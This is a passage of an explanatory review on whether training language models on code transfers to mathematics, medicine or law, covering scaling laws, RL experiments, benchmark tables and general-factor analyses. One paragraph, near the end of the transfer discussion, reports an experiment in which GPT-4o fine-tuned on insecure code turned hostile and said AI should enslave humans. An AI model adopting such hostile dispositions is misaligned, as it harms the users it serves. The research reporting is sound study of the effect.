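*The Magic Correlations* (Fan, Paparas and colleagues, 2026) compared training mixtures with 25, 35 and 45% code. Models trained on more code did worse on two tests of common sense about physical objects and somewhat better on questions about social situations. The mixtures with more code also had much less web text and more reference material, so code may not be the cause. Still, Zhao and colleagues found small losses on the same two tests, and a loss is plausible because programs contain little about how to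 use everyday objects.

Fan and colleagues also found that, on one test of whether a sentence follows from another, more code went with slightly better scores for a model with 240 million parameters but clearly worse scores for one with a billion. Since the effect can reverse between two small models, results from small models are a poor guide to very large ones.

### Why would code help at all?

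Training on code could help for several reasons. Code spells out a procedure step by step. It requires the reader to keep track of variables as their values change. It connects distant passages, as when line 900 calls a function defined on line 10. It may also simply be cleaner than the average web page.

The tracking explanation has some fairly specific support. In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) tested whether models can follow changes described in ordinary English, such as where a key is after someone puts it in a drawer and later moves it to a coat pocket. Models with a lot of additional code training did better than the models they were built from. As with Code Llama, the code-trained models had also had more training overall, but additional training on mathematics brought no consistent benefit. So the improvement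 probably isn't just the result of more training or more formal material.

There is also evidence that the structure of code matters. Uchiyama, Kojima and colleagues (2024), in *Which Programming Language and What Features at Pre-training Stage...*, trained models from scratch on either a single programming language or ordinary text. Nearly all the code models did better than the text models on logic puzzles that require no knowledge of the world. The results also depended on how deeply the programs nested one operation inside another.

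For *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned existing models (trained them further on a smaller set of examples) 3,331 times, often on code they had altered to see which of its features help. Changes to the code's form, such as deleting all the spaces, generally did more harm than changes to its meaning, such as renaming variables or scrambling comments. Pseudocode and flowcharts often worked as well as real code, except for writing programs. But when the researchers rewrote the programs as numbered steps in plain English, the benefit mostly disappeared. Spelling out the steps is apparently not enough, and something about the compact layout of loops and branches seems to matter. However, the researchers counted pseudocode and flowcharts as changes to form too, so the contrast between form and meaning is not clear-cut.

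Cleanliness explains less of code's benefit, since code with absurd or misleading comments remained surprisingly useful in these experiments. Quality does matter in pretraining. When Aryabumi and colleagues replaced a tenth of their web code with verified, computer-generated Python problems, reasoning improved by 9%. But this shows that good code helps more than mediocre code, not that code helps more than text because it is cleaner. Petty and colleagues ruled out the related explanation that code merely teaches models to produce tidy formulas. Models trained on more code were generally no better at balancing their parentheses, so they must have become better at working out the content.

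Zhao and colleagues tested code-like structure without using programs. They trained a simple classifier to recognize text laid out like code, used it to select mathematical documents, and replaced ordinary mathematical text in the training data with these documents. Mathematics scores rose by 17.6% on average, while programming scores hardly changed. The selected documents were about five times as long as ordinary ones, so their length may explain part of the gain, as may the connections between distant passages in long documents. There is little direct evidence that these connections contribute.

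Even where code helps, the benefit is uneven. In fine-tuning experiments by Waheed and colleagues, training data that was all code or half code gave the best results on 64% of language tasks. Chance alone would give 50%, because two of the four options included code. *Not All Code Is Equal* (2026), another fine-tuning study, found that the gains varied between models and tests and were largest with code of intermediate complexity.

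These results mostly seem to fit Thorndike's theory that learning transfers between tasks that share elements. Turning a sentence into a formula involves nesting, as programming does, and tracking a key as it moves from a drawer to a pocket is similar to tracking a variable, but knowing how many legs a horse has resembles neither. On this evidence, reading code might help a model keep track of a patient's changing list of drugs, but it won't teach the model what the drugs do.

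### Measuring transfer in units of data

The idea of transfer as faster learning has an exact counterpart in machine learning. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), then at OpenAI, asked in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* how much training data earlier learning saves. They trained some models on Python from scratch and others on English first, then measured how well each predicted new Python code. The "effective data transferred", *D<sub>T</sub>*, is the additional Python that a model of the same size, starting from scratch, would need to match the one that began with English. When Python was scarce, a simple formula fitted well:

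$$D_T = k \, D_F^{\alpha} \, N^{\beta}$$

Here *D<sub>F</sub>* is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning, and *N* is the number of parameters. For transfer from English to Python, *k* is about 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

For a model with 40 million parameters trained on 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives a transfer of about 140 million characters, or some 470 times the amount of Python in its training. The measured figure was nearer 1,000 times, so the formula is only a rough guide to any single case.

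In this setting, larger models make much better use of what they learned elsewhere. Making the model ten times larger multiplies the transfer by 10<sup>0.38</sup>, or about 2.4, while using ten times as much Python multiplies it by only 10<sup>0.18</sup>, or about 1.5. Getting the same 2.4-fold increase from data alone would take 10<sup>0.38/0.18</sup>, or roughly 130, times as much Python.

The law describes transfer from text to code, the opposite of the direction at issue here, so it doesn't show that a large enough coding model will pick up medicine from a handful of cases. Hernandez and colleagues stress that α depends on the direction of transfer, and they tested transfer only to Python. Closely related training data also helped less than they expected. For a model that had seen almost no Python, making half the pretraining data code in other programming languages provided only about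 ten times as much effective Python data as English alone. When Python was plentiful, small models pretrained on English ended up worse than those trained from scratch.

A later experiment in the same direction, *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026), varied 30% of the pretraining data and found that the exercises models learned most easily didn't necessarily improve their coding the most. The best mixture used synthetic exercises for a quarter of that 30% and material close to the target for the rest, while filling the whole 30% with exercises did worse than using none.

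*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a formula that makes the limits of transfer easier to see. If *p* is the amount of pretraining data and *f* the amount of fine-tuning data, the model's prediction error is:

$$L = (A\,p^{-a} + G)\,f^{-b} + E$$

*E* is the error that no amount of data removes, and *A*, *a* and *b* are fitted constants. More pretraining shrinks the first term in the brackets towards zero but doesn't change *G*, the "transfer gap". If the gap between code and medicine is large, developers will still have to collect medical cases even with unlimited code, though a few cases may be enough if it is small.

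Both laws concern how well a model predicts text. Hernandez and colleagues cautioned that theirs might not carry over to reinforcement learning.

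## Does reinforcement learning on coding tasks carry over to other domains?

Much of the skill of today's coding agents comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a stage of training that follows pretraining. Researchers have run the two-copy comparison on this stage too, but the results are less clear than those for pretraining. Several of the most dramatic ones seem to reflect how models format their answers.

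### How a model learns from tests

Suppose a calendar program gives the wrong date in leap years. The model gets the bug report and the code and writes, say, eight fixes, which differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random. Each patched program then runs against a set of tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can't do damage. A fix that passes every test gets a reward of 1, and any other gets 0.

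Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO, which scores each attempt against the others at the same problem. If attempt *i* earns reward *R<sub>i</sub>*, its score is:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If two of the eight repairs pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success scores +1.7 and each failure –0.6. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the words of the successful attempts slightly more likely and those of the failed attempts slightly less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing because the attempts all score the same, so developers try to pick problems of medium difficulty.

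The algorithm rewards an attempt as a whole. If the model listed three possible causes before it fixed a bug, training strengthens the habit of listing causes, which might also help it diagnose a patient. Training strengthens habits that are useful only in software just as much, such as looking for the file where a function is defined.

For agents, one attempt can be a long series of actions. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), an agent in training looks for the defect, proposes a fix, runs the tests and tries again, for up to 200 turns per attempt. Each training step covers 16 problems, with 64 attempts at each.

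Pretraining mostly shows a model finished code, without the wrong guesses and error messages that came before it. Reinforcement learning matters so much for coding agents because it lets the model practise the whole job. It has become the standard way to teach multi-step reasoning and tool use, according to *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026). *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a leading Chinese model, credits the model's gains in reasoning to more computing power for reinforcement learning.

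### Eighteen models before and after

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison. It compares 18 open models, with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, with the models they started from. The developers of all 18 had disclosed what they used for reinforcement learning. The comparison uses 16 benchmarks, with four in mathematics, seven in coding, and five in what the paper calls knowledge-intensive reasoning, which includes medicine, law and finance. On average, scores rose by 2.87 percentage points on the kinds of task the model had practised and fell by 3.19 points on other kinds.

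Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained an average of 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in coding, but lost 0.3 on the knowledge tests. Those trained only on code improved more in mathematics (15.4 points) than in coding (9.5).

These averages conceal a huge spread. Here are the five models trained only on code:

| Model | In-domain change | Out-of-domain change |
|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder, 1.5 billion parameters | +4.6 | +4.0 |
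| DeepCoder, 14 billion | –1.9 | –5.7 |
| Absolute Zero Coder, 3 billion | –6.3 | +2.6 |
| Absolute Zero Coder, 7 billion | +30.1 | –23.3 |
| Absolute Zero Coder, 14 billion | +25.0 | +24.3 |

The averages depend heavily on a few models. Excluding the three largest losses would make the average out-of-domain change a gain of about 1.3 points, but also excluding the largest gain would make it a loss of 0.3 points. The in-domain average depends just as heavily on a few models, dropping to slightly below zero without the two larger Absolute Zero models. Still, 12 of the 18 models did worse out-of-domain, and the median change was a loss of about 2.5 points.

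Some of the extreme results probably have little to do with reasoning. Before reinforcement learning, the 14-billion-parameter Absolute Zero model solved only 5% of a set of simple Python problems, while the 3-billion-parameter version solved 67%. The larger model was probably giving answers in a form that the grading program couldn't read, since it is unlikely to have been that much worse at Python. After training, it solved 82%, and its score on questions about medical abstracts rose from 8% to 63%. If it mainly learned to format its answers correctly, that would explain both gains.

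Performance in other domains can also fall after training on code. One model trained on code and mathematics dropped from 64% to 7% on a benchmark of judging whether statements about tables are true, where guessing would get about half right.

The averages also weight each benchmark by its number of questions. The 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero model improved on six of its nine out-of-domain benchmarks, including from 11% to 80% on grade-school mathematics. Its average still fell by 23 points because its score on the very large LegalBench dropped from 62% to 18%. Its gain in grade-school mathematics also substantially raised the average for code-trained models. Only two of those five models improved on all four mathematics benchmarks.

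### The same model with different practice

Hu and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from a different domain: mathematics, code or knowledge-intensive reasoning. This table shows the percentage of correct answers for the original model and two of the copies.

| Benchmark | Original | After code | After mathematics |
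|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench (programs that use code libraries) | 11.2 | 25.3 | 10.9 |
| HumanEval (short functions) | 65.2 | 53.0 | 68.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (competition programming) | 17.5 | 15.8 | 20.3 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 74.7 | 70.0 | 78.9 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 84.2 | 84.7 | 87.1 |
| PubMedQA (questions about medical abstracts) | 61.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 26.1 | 22.2 | 23.3 |
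| LegalBench | 58.6 | 59.1 | 58.5 |
| FinBench | 52.0 | 47.2 | 44.7 |

Training on mathematics improved coding, but the reverse wasn't reliably true, so the claim that the two help each other rests mainly on the comparison of existing models. Neither kind of training helped much with law or finance, and scores on the two medical benchmarks moved in opposite directions. On all the knowledge tests combined, the code-trained copy did significantly worse than the original. In coding, it improved a lot on programs that use libraries but got much worse on short functions.

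With one run per domain, differences of a few points may be luck. The model was also too small to know much medicine, as its score of 26% on medical exams shows, and coding practice can't bring out knowledge a model doesn't have.

To explain the pattern, Hu and colleagues measured how similar the domains are. They had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solve 1,470 problems, and a second model labelled each step of its reasoning as planning, calculating, checking and so on. They then compared the mix of steps in each pair of domains using the Jeffreys divergence:

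$$J(P, Q) = \sum_k (p_k - q_k) \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Here *p<sub>k</sub>* and *q<sub>k</sub>* are the shares of step type *k* in the two domains, and *J* is zero when the shares are identical. *J* was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and the knowledge tests, and 0.69 between code and the knowledge tests. This is roughly what Thorndike's theory of shared elements would predict, except that *J* ignores what the steps are about, so checking a sum and checking a drug interaction both count as checking.

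### Six domains

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) found more transfer. They trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, each time on 3,000 problems from one of six domains. Scores in mathematics, code and science generally rose even when the models had trained on a different domain. Scores on logic puzzles, questions about tables and "simulation" (predicting what a program will do without running it) rose meaningfully only after training in the same domain. The simulation result is surprising because the task is so close to programming.

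Cheng, Hao and colleagues suspect that the amount of pretraining explains the difference. Pretraining data includes a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so training on almost any reasoning task may bring out abilities that models already have. The data also includes plenty of medicine and law, so if this explanation is right, training on coding tasks should help there too, at least in models large enough to retain that material. The experiment didn't test this, because none of its six domains was medicine or law.

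Two details make the result less encouraging. For each training run, the researchers reported the version of the model with the best average over all the tests, which favours versions that did well outside their training domain. Practice in other domains also helped much less on hard tests, such as competition mathematics, than on easy ones.

Training on harder problems may also transfer less. When the researchers trained a model on mostly difficult mathematics instead of a mixture, it scored 21.7% instead of 15.8% on a hard competition, but 73.1% instead of 82.3% on writing short functions. This could become a bigger concern as coding models improve, because developers need harder problems to train them on.

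### The starting model matters

Reinforcement learning on coding tasks can make one version of a model better in other domains and another version worse. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on 12,000 coding problems. The base version had previously only been pretrained, while the instruction-tuned version had also been trained to follow requests. The instruction-tuned version improved on four of five tests of mathematics and logic, including a rise from 69% to 72% on competition mathematics. The base version got worse on four of the five, and fell from 56% to 51% on the same mathematics test.

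Li and colleagues examined the base version's answers and found that it had picked up the rigid format of the coding problems, which made its answers to other questions hard to extract. Its one improvement, from almost zero to 31% on a set of logic puzzles, may also be due to format, since the instruction-tuned version started at about 31%. Some of the gains were tiny. On a test with only 30 questions, the instruction-tuned version got one more right than before.

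It would be tempting to conclude that transfer requires instruction tuning first. But Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, saw nearly the reverse after training on mathematics. They gave the same 48,000 problems to a base model from the Qwen family, with 14 billion parameters, and an instruction-tuned one from the Gemma family, with 12 billion. Both improved in mathematics overall, but on 8 of the 14 other benchmarks one gained and the other lost. These are five of the eight:

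| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Health-care exams | 36.1 | 37.0 | 39.2 | 38.7 |
| Planning | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Using software tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |

The models differ in both family and instruction tuning, so the experiment can't show which difference reversed the effects. One experiment on one model is also weak evidence of how the next model will behave.

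The same researchers also produced some of the best evidence that coding practice helps with mathematics. They trained another copy of the Qwen model for the same number of steps, with 5,000 coding problems added to the mathematics. It scored 46.2% on a competition for strong high-school students, compared with 33.1% for the copy trained on mathematics alone, and did better on the three other mathematics benchmarks. Its planning score rose from 66.1% to 72.1%. Its scores on health-care exams hardly changed, and its tool use got slightly worse. There was again only one run per mixture, but the improvement in mathematics is large and consistent, and it contradicts the result from Hu and colleagues' much smaller model.

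### What changes inside the model

Cheng, Huang and colleagues suggest that results vary so much because reinforcement learning mostly changes which strategies a model prefers. They compared the Qwen model's answers to 240 questions before and after its training on mathematics, using 16 answers per question each time. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the later answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the earlier 16, though it may just have been rare before training.

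They formalize this by treating each answer as a choice of strategy followed by its execution. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove how training on problems *x<sub>i</sub>* changes the chance that the model picks strategy *z* on a new question *x′*:

$$\pi_{\text{after}}(z \mid x') \propto \pi_{\text{before}}(z \mid x') \prod_i \left[ \frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(z \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(z \mid x_i)} \right]^{c(x', x_i)}$$

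The exponent *c* measures how much the new question resembles a training problem in the model's internal representation. Suppose practice on one bug makes the model four times as likely to use the strategy of changing one thing at a time. Before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, the strategy's weight on a medical question doubles if *c* is 0.5 and stays the same if *c* is zero.

The resemblance between tasks therefore affects how strongly a habit carries over, but not whether it helps. For example, changing one thing at a time works well when adjusting a patient's medicines in a routine case, but badly in an emergency. A model that already favours the right strategy for a new task can get worse by learning a different one, while a model that rarely uses the right strategy may improve. That would fit the opposite results for Qwen and Gemma, although the researchers analyzed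 strategies only in Qwen.

Much of the improvement is in reliability. With one attempt per problem, the Qwen model's score on a standard mathematics test rose from 73% to 87%. But when the researchers counted a problem as solved if any of 1,024 attempts was right, the score fell slightly, from 97.8% to 96.6%. The model had become much better at finding answers it could already reach given enough attempts. There are exceptions, including a planning task where the score with 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. But if reinforcement learning on code mostly makes existing coding abilities more reliable, there is less reason to expect it to make a model better at medicine.

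### Even other coding tasks don't always benefit

Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, tested whether practice at one kind of coding helps with other kinds, as one might expect. They studied seven models whose developers had trained them to do well on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports. Nearly half of the problems in its standard version come from one project, Django, a toolkit for building websites. The researchers therefore made new tasks from Django's code: writing a function from its description, completing a half-written function, and repairing a broken one. They also used LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, as a test less similar to SWE-bench.

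The training raised scores on SWE-bench by 13 to 33 points, but on the four other tests, scores fell in 18 of 28 comparisons. One model went from solving 7% of SWE-bench to 40%, while its success rate at repairing a broken Django function dropped from 47% to 40%.

The new tasks gave the models no tools and no chance to explore the project. The models may therefore have learned to work as agents (searching a project, editing files and submitting a fix) more than they learned to repair code. Working as an agent is a useful skill, but it is narrower than "coding ability".

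But this is weak evidence about reinforcement learning, because most of the seven models had learned by imitating recorded solutions. Imitation seems to cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning does. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained the Gemma model on worked solutions to mathematics problems, it got worse on every benchmark outside mathematics, and its score on LiveCodeBench fell from 30.5% to 8.9%. DeepSWE-Preview, the only model in Shibaev and colleagues' comparison that had learned through reinforcement learning, did better than the rest, but little of its improvement transferred. It gained 19 points on SWE-bench but only 0.3, 0.8 and 4.5 points on the three Django tasks, and it lost 0.9 points on LiveCodeBench.

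Results from a much larger model show that transfer within software can be substantial. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.7 Code, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, improved on all six outside benchmarks after reinforcement learning on just 1,700 tasks written by experts. Its score rose from 67% to 82% on a set of command-line tasks and from 31% to 43% on a set of software problems.

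The training also reduced some general faults. The model became less likely to forget a requirement, to test only the cases its program already handled, to break something that worked, or to rely on an assumption it had not checked. Careful lawyers avoid much the same mistakes, so these improvements could plausibly carry over to a field as distant as law. But all six benchmarks consist of software or command-line work, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model also became more careful with contracts.

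### Would larger models show more transfer?

Much of the evidence against transfer comes from small models. In pretraining, larger models made much better use of what they had learned elsewhere, and the same might be true in reinforcement learning.

In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim of gains beyond the training task. They trained Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model to fix real bugs. They rewarded it for how closely its fix matched the developer's rather than for passing tests, which would have required running millions of programs. They report that the model developed "generalized reasoning skills" and improved on five other kinds of task.

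Three of the five tests are also about code, and on one of them, which covers the use of software libraries, the model scored the same before and after training. Its score for predicting the output of short programs rose from 62% to 76%, although Cheng, Hao and colleagues had found that improving at this skill mostly required training on it directly. Its mathematics score rose from 63% to 74%. But the original model often ignored the required answer format, and when Wei and colleagues accepted another common format, the gain shrank from 10.5 points to 2.8.

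The fifth test, MMLU, comes closest to measuring expert work because it covers dozens of academic and professional subjects, including law and medicine. The model's score rose from 86.49% to 86.82%, while the score of a version that learned from worked examples fell to 85.26%. A gain of a third of a percentage point is far too small to support a claim about medicine or law.

In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of model size, though only for mathematics. They trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 problems. Larger models learned mathematics more efficiently, but size did not noticeably increase transfer to other domains. Models of every size improved only marginally in coding and on graduate-level questions from other subjects, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

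Another limit may depend more on the reward than on size. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares training with an automatic checker and training with a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Practice on ordinary chat questions with a reward model improved mathematics almost as much as practice on mathematics with a checker. But models trained with a checker soon stopped improving on open-ended tasks, whatever questions they practised on. The training runs were short and covered single answers, not long tasks. Still, much of what lawyers and doctors produce is open-ended, such as a legal opinion or a treatment plan, so these results are a reason not to expect training on code and tests alone to help much with such work.

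### Frontier models train on many things at once

The main objection to all this evidence is that the experiments train models on a narrow range of tasks to isolate the effect of each domain, while leading developers combine many kinds of task. Researchers outside the big companies are moving in the same direction. *CARE-RL* (2026) describes a shift from single domains with automatic checks towards mixtures of different abilities and rewards.

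Training on several domains together does seem to prevent some of the damage. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained a model on all six of their domains, it generally matched or beat the single-domain models in their own domains. Hu and colleagues had less success mixing their three domains. Their model gained 1.9 points in coding but lost 3.6 in mathematics and 2.2 on the knowledge tests, although the model was tiny and they did not try to optimize the mixture.

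The objection is a good reason not to assume that training a frontier model on coding will make it worse at law, but it doesn't show that the training will make it better. If the mixture also includes contracts and medical cases, practice on those may explain any gains in law and medicine, which would be the method route rather than direct transfer. The more varied the training, the weaker a model's success in medicine is as evidence of transfer from code.

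To settle the question, a developer would have to train two copies of a frontier model with reinforcement learning on the same broad mixture of tasks, but leave the coding tasks out for one copy. Ideally, the developer would also test whether training on coding speeds up learning in other domains, which none of these experiments measured. The evidence so far favours some transfer from coding to mathematics and other software work, though the amount differs greatly between models. It suggests very little transfer to fields that depend on other knowledge.

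### Attitudes may spread further than skills

One experiment suggests that narrow training on code can also change how a model behaves in unrelated areas. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to imitate 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The model had apparently learned the malice implied by the original examples as well as the faulty code. This was imitation rather than reinforcement learning, but it shows why dispositions could spread further than skills. Hostility towards the user can affect an answer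 on any subject, while a correct diagnosis requires medical knowledge that code doesn't contain.

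## Do an AI model's skills rise and fall together?

Training a small model on code does little for its legal skills, yet a company's new flagship model usually beats the old one at coding, law and nearly everything else. Similarly, people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even though practice at one skill rarely improves the rest. In both cases the skills are correlated, but this can happen without improvement in one skill carrying over to the others.

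### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who score well on one kind of mental test tend to score well on very different kinds. Later psychologists found the same thing in many populations and with many sets of tests. As a result, a single statistical dimension called the general factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in people's scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). The general factor also strongly predicts how people do at school and at work.

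Nobody has settled what causes the general factor. Some psychologists think it reflects one underlying capacity, such as the speed or efficiency of the brain. Others think each test draws on many small mental processes, so any two tests share some of them and their scores correlate without a single underlying ability. A third theory is that abilities help one another grow during childhood, which would be a slow kind of transfer. Krakauer points out that the general factor holds up as a statistical summary whichever theory is right.

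Suppose a good programmer goes to medical school and learns faster than her classmates. We can't tell from her grades whether programming taught her something useful for medicine, or whether programming attracts quick learners and she would have done just as well if she had spent those years playing the violin.

### Rising together without transfer

The same ambiguity affects AI models. Suppose a company trains four models, each with twice the computing power of the one before, and splits each model's training equally between code and legal texts. Each doubling adds ten points to both the coding and legal scores, even though neither skill affects the other.

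| Model | Computing power | Coding score | Law score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 40 | 30 |
| B | 2 | 50 | 40 |
| C | 4 | 60 | 50 |
| D | 8 | 70 | 60 |

The correlation between coding and law scores is 1, and a general factor accounts for all the variance. But if the company gives model D extra coding practice until it scores 80 in coding, its law score stays at 60, although someone who saw only the scores might predict 70. The two scores had risen together because the company's computing power raised both. Better data or a better training algorithm could also raise both scores.

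If the extra coding practice replaced some legal text, the law score would fall. Among models with the same computing power, coding and law scores would then be negatively correlated, even though they rise together from one generation to the next.

The table would look the same if the company had trained only on code and the models had picked up all their legal skill from it, so the correlation doesn't count against transfer either. Only an experiment such as the two-copy comparison can show whether the legal skill came from training on code.

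Real benchmark scores have this problem too. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The difference is surprisingly small, but Epoch warns that these figures depend heavily on which models a benchmark covers. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order.

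### One large dimension and a small one

To see what else is in the scores, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis. This method looks for the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then for a second sum, unrelated to the first, that captures as much as possible of what remains. In the simple case where every pair of *K* tests has the same positive correlation *r*, the first component's share of the variance is:

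$$\text{share} = \frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

With ten unrelated tests, the share would be only 10%. If each pair had a correlation of 0.5, it would be 55%.

Epoch used benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. Many scores were missing, so it filled the gaps with estimates based on the nearest matches in the data, which probably makes the scores look more orderly than they are. The first component, which Epoch calls "general capability", captured about half the variance. All the large weights were positive, ranging from 0.30 for a test of graduate-level science to 0.19 for the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. SWE-bench Verified, the standard version of the bug-fixing benchmark, had a weight of 0.23.

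The second component was much smaller, and only borderline significant when Epoch compared it with random data. It gave positive weights to tasks in which a model works as an agent, such as office work or operating a computer, and negative weights to understanding video and to very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all made by OpenAI.

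Epoch describes two worlds that could produce a large first component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, so improving it helps everywhere. In the "contingent" world, a model has many abilities that each take separate work to improve, but developers improve them all because customers want models that can do many things. AI's history has examples of both. Early language models learned only to predict text and soon beat specialized systems at many language tasks, while AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and useless for anything else.

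Epoch sees Claudiness as a bit of evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models became excellent at that but not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Companies are also spending heavily on specialized training tasks for particular industries. That would be less necessary in a deep world, although companies might do it even if the training generalizes well.

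The purely deep world is hard to reconcile with the experiments in which training on one domain made small models worse at others. Some mixture of the two is more likely, and forecasts depend heavily on the proportions. In a mostly contingent world, a rise in coding scores predicts a rise in law scores only while developers keep investing in both. If a company in that world moved its effort from law to automating its own research, its models would improve more slowly at law.

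Epoch suggests testing a model on something very unusual and checking whether the score follows general capability. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell what is unusual for the model. Tests that top models fail also tend to attract more attention, which would bias the sample.

### What other analyses find

Two other analyses found a larger general factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Krakauer got 90% for 19 models and 5 benchmarks. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because they depend on the number of tests and how much the models differ in ability.

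Krakauer also checked how much of the pattern comes from newer models being better at everything. He fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analyzed only how far each model was above or below the line. The general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, so release dates explain part of it but not most. However, models released on the same day can differ enormously in size and data quality, and this adjustment doesn't remove those differences. Much of the remaining 77% could still have a shared cause like the one in the invented example.

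The general factor may have weakened. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, when most developers were simply making models bigger. It accounted for only 64% among models released after September 2024, when developers began training them to reason at length. But that group contains only four models, too few to establish a trend.

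Krakauer also removed the general factor and examined the remaining correlations. Most were negative, with an average of –0.24, which he takes as a sign of underlying specialization. The average is weak evidence for this, because removing the common factor from five tests with nearly equal weights, as these had, forces it to about –0.25 almost regardless of what the models are like. The individual correlations are more informative. Writing short programs correlated positively with grade-school arithmetic (0.53) and negatively with graduate-level science (–0.68), so a model that is unusually good at routine coding for its general level is, if anything, unusually weak at hard science questions.

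In May 2026 Epoch AI published a breakdown of its general capability index by subject. Its *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude have done better at software than their general score would predict. The shortfall in mathematics may be closing, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had mathematics scores within one point of their general scores. Anthropic's work on coding may have eventually helped with mathematics, or Anthropic may have trained its models on more mathematics.

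These scores can't show how fast models are improving in each subject. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a mathematics score of 160 means a model does as well at mathematics as expected of a model with a general score of 160. Epoch adjusts each subject's scale to match the general one, so mathematics and software scores would appear to rise at the same rate even if models were improving much faster in one of them. Time horizons avoid this problem because they compare models with people.

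### Time horizons outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks. The horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and programming were all between about 50 and 200 minutes and doubling every two to six months. On tasks that require operating a computer through its screen or a web browser, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. The time Tesla's self-driving software could drive between failures was also growing exponentially, but took around 20 months to double.

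Tesla's software is a separate system that nobody trained to fix bugs, so coding practice can't be the reason it improved. This is a reason for caution about the other curves, since two fields can both show exponential growth simply because companies are investing in both.

The gap in computer use suggests that transfer has limits. The models could already do programming tasks that take a person more than an hour, yet they struggled with on-screen errands that take a few minutes. Part of the reason may be shallow, though. On one of these benchmarks, 75% of the failures examined came from inaccurate mouse clicks.

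The estimates are rough. For some benchmarks METR had only an overall score, so it assumed that difficulty rises with task length as it does on METR's own tasks. Several benchmarks had no measured human times, so METR estimated them. The method failed for video because questions about long videos were hardly more difficult than questions about short ones. METR also noted that the two most common highly paid jobs in the United States are management and nursing, and that the benchmarks mostly leave out the skills these jobs depend on. The similar doubling times are therefore some evidence about intellectual tasks with checkable answers, but very little evidence about work like management and nursing.

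AI models' skills were still uneven in METR's 2026 findings. METR's June progress report (2026) found that agents inside AI companies could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to verify. They were significantly weaker at work that required strategic judgement or anticipating an opponent. In November, Newsroom America reported that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's latest tests. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that results varied even within software. OpenAI's agents passed 79% of one set of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running finished models.

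### Judging a model as one would judge a person

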